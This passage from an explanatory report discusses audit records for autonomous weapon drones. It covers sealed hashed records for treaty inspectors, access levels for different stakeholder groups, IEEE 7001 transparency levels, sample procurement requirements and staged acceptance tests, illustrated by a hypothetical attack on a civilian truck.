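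Countries that import weapons may also know little about how the software chooses a target. On allAfrica, Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies recommends that African buyers require suppliers to disclose targeting functions and test results, and reassess the weapon after software changes. Hassen also wants the African Union to support impartial investigations, whoever supplied the weapon. Buyers can write the disclosure requirement into a contract without waiting for a treaty.

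The truck driver's family may not know which army sent the drone, so they first need to be able to ask an army whether one of its weapons attacked there at about that time. The army can search its logs for the place and hour and answer without revealing a score or a threshold. It could then tell the family where to complain or claim compensation.

An enemy could send the same question to find out whether an attack succeeded. The army should still answer, but it could protect itself by waiting some months or by answering through a neutral body that checks who is asking. The search also works only if the logs survive. If the drone had been a one-way weapon whose link failed at minute 18, the army might know only that the drone was somewhere in the area, and it should tell the family that.

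### Sealed records for inspectors

States that sign a treaty will want evidence that others obey it. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested using sealed records to provide it. The treaty they had in mind would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. Inspecting the hardware proves little, because the two can look identical from outside and a software update can turn one into the other.

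Under their proposal, a state would keep a record of each engagement, with evidence that a person had made the decision. It would seal the record and lodge its hash with the treaty organisation. If another state later questioned the attack, inspectors could ask to open the record and check it against the hash. The state must lodge the hash promptly, before it knows which attacks other states will question.

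Inspectors could also open records at random. Suppose a state has sealed 2,000 records, and in 40 of them no person really made the decision. If inspectors open 100, they have about an 87% chance of finding at least one of the 40. If there are only two such records, the chance falls to about 10%.

A state that does not want to reveal even how often it attacks could instead lodge one hash a day for all its records. A computer hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash is left. With 1,024 records, the state can later prove that a particular record was included by showing it and ten hashes. Adding dummy records would hide the true number of attacks.

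The greatest weakness is that a state can leave an attack out. A record that was never made has no hash, and a random check covers only sealed records. Inspectors would have to start from wreckage, satellite pictures or witnesses, and ask for the record of an attack at a given place and time. If the state denies that the weapon was its own, inspectors would have to rely on the kind of inference that investigators had to make in Zaporizhzhia.

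A sealed record can also be false from the start. A state could film an actor at a console, or have software enter the operator's approvals. Even a real operator may approve every target without looking. If the record shows 200 approvals at half a second each, inspectors can conclude that nobody was exercising judgement. But a state that expects this check can add a delay before each approval.

Opening a record would also expose what the sensors can detect and how operators work. Inspectors could read it in a guarded room and take away only their conclusion, but many states would refuse even this during a war. Their refusal would look suspicious but wouldn't prove a violation, because a state that had obeyed the treaty would also have secrets to protect.

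The proposal would need changes if the CCW's work led to a treaty that permits some autonomous weapons within limits. No person approves each target of such a weapon, so there is no approval to seal. For the drone, inspectors would need the approved area, time limit, target type and no-strike list, all sealed before launch, and then the flight log to compare with them. Sealing the limits is easy because they all exist on the ground before the drone takes off. The flight log depends on what the army required its supplier to build.

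## Writing one requirement that serves every group

A supplier can't build seven recorders, so an army has to combine the seven groups' needs into one requirement and put it in the contract before it buys the weapon. The table shows how to do this in six steps, using an example from the attack on the truck, where the log didn't show whether the behaviour policy received the fogging warning.

| Step | Result for the fogging warning |
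|---|---|
| 1. Collect each group's questions | Technicians, safety staff and lawyers all want to know whether the warning reached the policy |
| 2. Turn the questions into data items | A number for every warning, and with each decision the numbers of the warnings it used |
| 3. Find the conflicts | An enemy who reads this data learns that the drone ignores fog |
| 4. Set levels of access | All groups except policy makers see the entry, and the recorder encrypts it |
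| 5. Write a measurable requirement | "For each decision, the weapon shall store every active warning and whether the policy used it" |
| 6. Test it in an exercise before purchase | Staff fog a lens, and a technician has to find the answer without the supplier's help |

### Collecting the questions

An army can begin by interviewing the people who will use the records. *Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025), a master's thesis on the Royal Netherlands Army, gives an idea of what such interviews produce. It draws on three policy documents and eleven interviews, with four commanders, two policy makers, two legal advisers, two military AI specialists and a Ukrainian drone commander. Several had more than one role, including a captain who was also an AI modeller.

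Schipper found weaknesses before, during and after the use of autonomous weapons. Before use, the army had no formal rule on which software updates require a new legal review. During use, nobody can supervise a weapon that has lost its link. After use, reviewers depend on reports that soldiers may not want to write truthfully. Dutch commanders must report on every engagement, and a military police officer forwards reports of weapon use to the public prosecutor, but one interviewee said soldiers may feel that a truthful report betrays a comrade. Another said that after the Hawija bombing, the report listed civilian harm as "none" when the accurate answer was "unknown".

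Because of that last detail, the report form should offer "not known" as an answer and accept "none" only if somebody names the evidence for it.

The interviewees expected weapon logs to improve on human memory and liked the idea of replaying a mission in a simulator. They also warned that legal investigators would need colleagues who can read technical records.

Eleven interviews can reveal a need but not how common it is. The Dutch army was still exploring autonomous weapons, so most interviewees described expectations rather than experience. They could not discuss classified details, and some may have wanted to make their organisation look good. Schipper lists no maintenance technician or accident investigator among them, so an army that interviewed only the same kinds of people would miss much of what those two groups need.

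Interviewers will get better answers if they ask about a real incident. People who are asked "What should the weapon record?" are likely to answer "everything". If they are asked "What did you need to know last time and couldn't find out?", they will give a question that somebody can test. Interviewers should also speak to junior staff separately from their commanders.

In the Dutch system, a central procurement organisation handles all direct contact with manufacturers, so a technician's need reaches them second-hand. The army should therefore keep the original question beside each requirement, so that a supplier who proposes a cheaper solution can check whether it still answers that question.

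### From questions to requirements

A large collection of questions needs to be cut down. For *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (2021), a study for the US Navy by the research centre CNA, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen gathered 4,641 "risk elements" from almost 200 documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. They removed duplicates, split entries that contained more than one idea, and deleted those that nobody could measure, test or act on. They sorted the remaining 565 into 13 categories. Two of these cover audit logs, one for before a system enters service and one for its operation.

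Each element is a question that a buyer can turn into a "shall statement", the usual form of a requirement in a contract. For example, "Does the weapon record its warnings?" becomes "The weapon shall record its warnings." Commanders can use the same questions as a checklist before a mission.

Stumborg and colleagues also deleted concerns that autonomy did not introduce. That suited their purpose, but an army should keep such concerns in an audit requirement. Dirty lenses and wrong maps affect piloted drones too, but reviewers still need to distinguish them from a flaw in the behaviour policy.

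The elements were deliberately not ranked by how often they appeared. The ability to recognise a surrender came up in only two documents, although it clearly matters in many situations. Likewise, a need can be important even if only one of the seven groups has it. Perhaps only lawyers will ask when a commander opened a message, but a trial may depend on the answer.

A broad goal such as "auditability" must be made much more specific before anyone can build it. In *Towards Auditability Requirements Specification Using an Agent-Based Approach*, de Albuquerque, Nunes and colleagues (2020) did this for software that assigns lawsuits to judges, and tried it on more than 300,000 cases at Brazil's Superior Labor Court. They divided auditability into narrower properties and each property into actions. For traceability, for instance, the software had to store the date, place, people involved and reason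 for every change. One action often served several properties.

A weapon's audit requirement can be shorter than seven separate lists for the same reason. The nine data items in the earlier table, from the configuration record to the observed effect, cover most of what the groups ask for. But the burden of recording each item matters more on a drone, which has to fly and may be jammed, than on a court's computer.

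### Setting levels with IEEE 7001

The IEEE project mentioned in the first section became a standard, IEEE 7001, published in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). It defines transparency separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent.

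*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains how the levels worked in the draft. For accident investigators, level 1 requires a device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident. Level 2 requires a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements. Level 3 adds high-level decisions and a standard format, level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for displaying the log. An assessor only has to decide whether each feature is present.

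A buyer's contract has to name a level for every group, not simply ask for "compliance" with the standard. Under the draft, a system complied if it reached level 1 for a single group, and level 1 for users meant having a manual that explains how the robot behaves. A drone with a good manual and no recorder could therefore have complied.

The requirement should also explain why a higher level isn't needed. In Winfield and colleagues' example, accident investigators need only level 3 for a hospital cleaning robot, because it has few behaviours and does not learn. That reasoning doesn't apply to a drone whose camera network learned from examples, so its investigators need level 5.

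IEEE 7001 sets a minimum for what each group must be able to find out. Audit records for weapons also need a limit on what each group can find out, because a leaked log can help an enemy. The next table adapts the investigators' scale into levels of access, each of which includes the ones before it.

| Level | What the reader gets | What it reveals about the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A checked summary | A drone without a link destroyed a civilian truck |
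| 2 | Configuration, events, warnings and link status | The lens fogged at minute 12, and the link failed at minute 18 |
| 3 | Scores, rules and rejected alternatives | The policy used the camera's 0.81 and ignored the radar's 0.42 |
| 4 | Images, other inputs, approvals and messages | What the camera saw, and who approved the launch |
| 5 | Software and tools for replay | The average of the two scores would have prevented the attack |

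An army could assign the levels as follows.

| Group | Normal level | Level after a harmful attack | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 5, for trials | 5 | Operators' names |
| Commanders | 4, for their own unit | 3 | Other people's messages and statements |
| Technicians | 4, for the weapon under repair | 4 | Orders, and the names of approving officers |
| Manufacturers | 2, for the whole fleet | 5, under army supervision | Locations and mission orders |
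| Safety staff | 3 | 5 | Nothing in the weapon's record |
| Lawyers | 3, for the weapons review | 5, with a technical expert | Statements under safety privilege |
| Policy makers | 1 | 1, after an auditor with level 5 has checked it | Details that would endanger troops |

The commander's level falls after a harmful attack because the commander may be under investigation and could change their statement to match everyone else's. The outsider who joins the unit's review can look at the images and tell the commander whether the drones are safe to fly.

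### Settling the conflicts

Some needs remain incompatible even with levels of access. The table gives two workable settlements for each of five conflicts.

| Conflict | Settlement | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Candour against prosecution | Protect statements to safety staff, but give prosecutors the weapon's whole record | The court and the victim's family may never hear an admission |
| | Open every statement, but don't punish honest mistakes that people report within 48 hours | Some careless people escape punishment, and anyone who fears a war crimes charge stays silent |
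| Secrecy against public account | An auditor with security clearance checks the minister's statement | The public has to trust the auditor |
| | Publish most of the log after two years | Families wait, and the enemy learns how the weapon worked |
| Detail against weight, bandwidth and cost | Every drone keeps raw images around warnings, attacks and close scores | Raw images of anything that did not trigger the recording |
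| | One drone in ten keeps raw images of the whole flight | Raw images of nine attacks in ten |
| Manufacturer's ownership against independent reading | The army owns the logs and gets the decoder, and the company keeps its training data | Outsiders cannot fully investigate why the network gave a score |
| | A neutral custodian holds the decoder and training data, and releases them after an accident | Technicians cannot use them for everyday repairs |
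| Fast field review against preserving evidence | The unit copies the recorder, checks the copy and flies the drone again | Physical evidence, such as fog inside the lens |
| | The unit locks the drone away and flies a spare | The use of one drone, and the price of the spare |

The first settlement on candour is usually safer, because an army's promise not to punish someone does not bind a foreign or international court.

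An army can let an auditor review secret records now and can publish them later. The auditor gives the public an answer within days, and publication lets others check the auditor's work.

How much detail to record depends on who will use the images. Suppose a fault affects 2% of attacks and one drone in ten carries the large recorder. Then 500 attacks produce about 50 full sets of images, with a 64% chance that at least one shows the fault. That may be enough for a manufacturer studying the fleet, but a lawyer investigating the attack on one particular truck would have a 90% chance of finding no full set. Recording around important moments on every drone should therefore come first.

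Schipper's interviewees disagreed about how much a military must own. Some thought the defence ministry had to own both the data and the algorithms. Another would accept outside products if the ministry could verify them and had its own certification authority. For audit records, the army should at least insist on owning the logs and the decoder, because technicians need them every day. The custodian can hold the training data, so the two settlements also work together. (The wider dispute over data rights affects what this will cost.)

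Copying the evidence first takes a unit little time if the record is small. At 100 MB per second, 5 GB takes 50 seconds, but 336 GB of raw video takes 56 minutes. A unit under attack might skip the longer copy. The unit also needs its own copy in case the investigation becomes a criminal one. In the Netherlands, the defence ministry must stop its investigation if it suspects a crime, and prosecutors take over. They should receive the sealed original, and the unit should keep a copy to decide whether its other drones are safe.

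An army should name one official who can overrule all seven groups, and keep a record of that official's reasons with the requirement. The experts who reviewed the CNA list sometimes contradicted one another, and some objected to entries that conflicted with their own organisation's position. Stumborg and colleagues had no power to settle these disputes and recommended that the Pentagon do so.

### Why the cost of an audit matters

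Keeley argues in Williams and Scharre that people will audit a system less often if each audit costs more. If audits are too difficult, too slow or need too much specialist knowledge, he expects nobody to carry them out, which will lead to "mass-produced misbehaviour". He therefore wants buyers to count audits as part of the cost of owning the weapon.

Review time can change which weapon is cheapest. Suppose one supplier charges €1 million less for a fleet of drones, but each review takes two hours longer. If reviewers cost €100 an hour, the saving disappears after 5,000 reviews. At the pace of the American strikes on Iran, a force that reviewed every attack would reach that number in about two weeks.

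But an audit that takes little work may be shallow. One of Schipper's interviewees wanted a button that sends headquarters a list of targets, times and coordinates at the end of the day. This would save a great deal of work, but the list would record the truck as a destroyed armoured vehicle, because the camera software had labelled it as one.

Short reviews can find more faults than long ones for the same staff time. With 400 staff hours, an army can review 800 attacks for 30 minutes each or 100 attacks for four hours each. If 1% of attacks involve a fault, and a short review detects 20% of faults and a long one 80%, the short reviews would find 1.6 faults on average and the long ones 0.8. Because the army can do eight times as many short reviews, they find more faults on average as long as a short review is more than an eighth as likely as a long one to detect a fault.

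This reasoning fails for faults that short reviews cannot detect, such as when both sensors produce the same wrong label, because eight hundred short reviews would miss them just as one would. Keeley is right about cost, but the army should reduce it with better indexes, decoders and replay tools, not by dropping the difficult questions. The contract should therefore limit the time needed to answer a specific question correctly, instead of the time for "a review".

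### Four sample requirements

The requirements below are illustrations. An army would have to choose its own numbers for its own weapon.

| Sample requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| For at least 99% of the vehicles it assesses, the weapon shall store each sensor's score, the combined score, the version of the no-strike list, every active warning and whether the policy used it | Show the weapon 300 different vehicles, some with warnings switched on. No record may be incomplete |
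| In at least 95% of flights that lose the link, the ground station shall hold every warning that the weapon issued up to two seconds before the loss | Trigger warnings and cut the link at random moments in 60 flights. No such warning may be missing |
| Using only the delivered tools and no connection to the supplier, army engineers shall be able to reproduce at least 99% of decisions, with every score within 0.001 of the original | Replay 300 separate decisions. Every one must match |
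| Two members of a unit with one day's training shall be able to copy the recorder, check the copy and find the scores, warnings and link status for an attack within 30 minutes | Choose ten pairs by lot. At least nine must succeed |

The first three tests give 95% confidence in the stated percentages, by the calculation used earlier for trials without a failure. The last test is much weaker, because nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%. Testing more pairs would help, but would take more soldiers away from their work.

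Each number in the requirement involves a tradeoff. If the army demands every warning up to the last tenth of a second, the weapon may have to transmit continuously, which makes it easier to find. If the army allows scores to differ by 0.05 in a replay, the truck's score of 0.81 could come out as 0.76, and engineers might not notice that they had the wrong software.

Stumborg and colleagues recommend making features that support ethical use a "key performance parameter", the American term for a property a system must have to be militarily effective. Such parameters normally include a threshold, which is the minimum, and an objective, which is what the buyer hopes for. In the last sample requirement, the threshold might be 30 minutes and the objective 10 minutes. Giving audit records this status would make it harder for a programme to quietly drop the recorder if the drone is too heavy.

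### The acceptance test

A weapon can meet every separate requirement and still leave a group unable to find out what it needs to know. Before buying the weapon, the army should stage an incident and ask each group to investigate it using only the access that group would have once the weapon was in service. The organisers might place an unarmoured truck on a test range, use a dummy warhead, and secretly choose what goes wrong.

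| Group | What it must establish | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders | What happened, and whether the other drones may fly | 30 minutes |
| Technicians | Which part, data or instruction to replace or correct | 4 hours |
| Policy makers | A public statement that an auditor can confirm | 1 day |
| Testers | Whether the fault appears again under the same conditions | 2 days |
| Manufacturers | Which other drones share the fault | 3 days |
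| Safety staff | Which safeguard failed, and why | 5 days |
| Lawyers | Who made each relevant decision, and what that person knew | 5 days |

The participants should be ordinary staff chosen by lot, and the supplier's engineers should attend only if they are acting as the manufacturer. Several incidents are needed because a group might guess the cause of one. If the organisers draw each cause at random from four possibilities, such as fog, a decoy, an old no-strike list and a software error, a group that guesses has a one in four chance of being right about one incident and a one in 256 chance of being right about all four if it is given four.

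In another incident, the organisers should remove data that the groups need. The groups should then conclude that they cannot answer the question from the record, and a group that confidently names a cause fails. This tests for overconfidence, which explanations can encourage. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanation tools led people to trust a model too much. The organisers should also alter one log entry and see whether anyone notices.

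If a group fails the test, the organisers need to find out whether the data was missing, closed to that group, or available but too hard to find. The supplier has to correct missing or hard-to-find data, and the army has to correct access. The army should repeat the test after major updates, since a new log format can make an old decoder useless.

Some failures will appear only in service. The army should rewrite the requirement, starting from the question that went unanswered, if it sees signs such as these:

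- Units have to telephone the supplier to read a log.
- Reviewers keep private spreadsheets of information that the official record lacks.
- Reports blame "operator error" for incidents that have little in common.
- Reports give civilian harm as "none" when nobody looked.
- Recorder copies pile up unread.
- Replays stop matching the original scores after an update.
- Two groups give different accounts of the same attack and cannot find the entry on which they disagree.
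- Officials have approved so many exceptions that most weapons fly without the full recorder.
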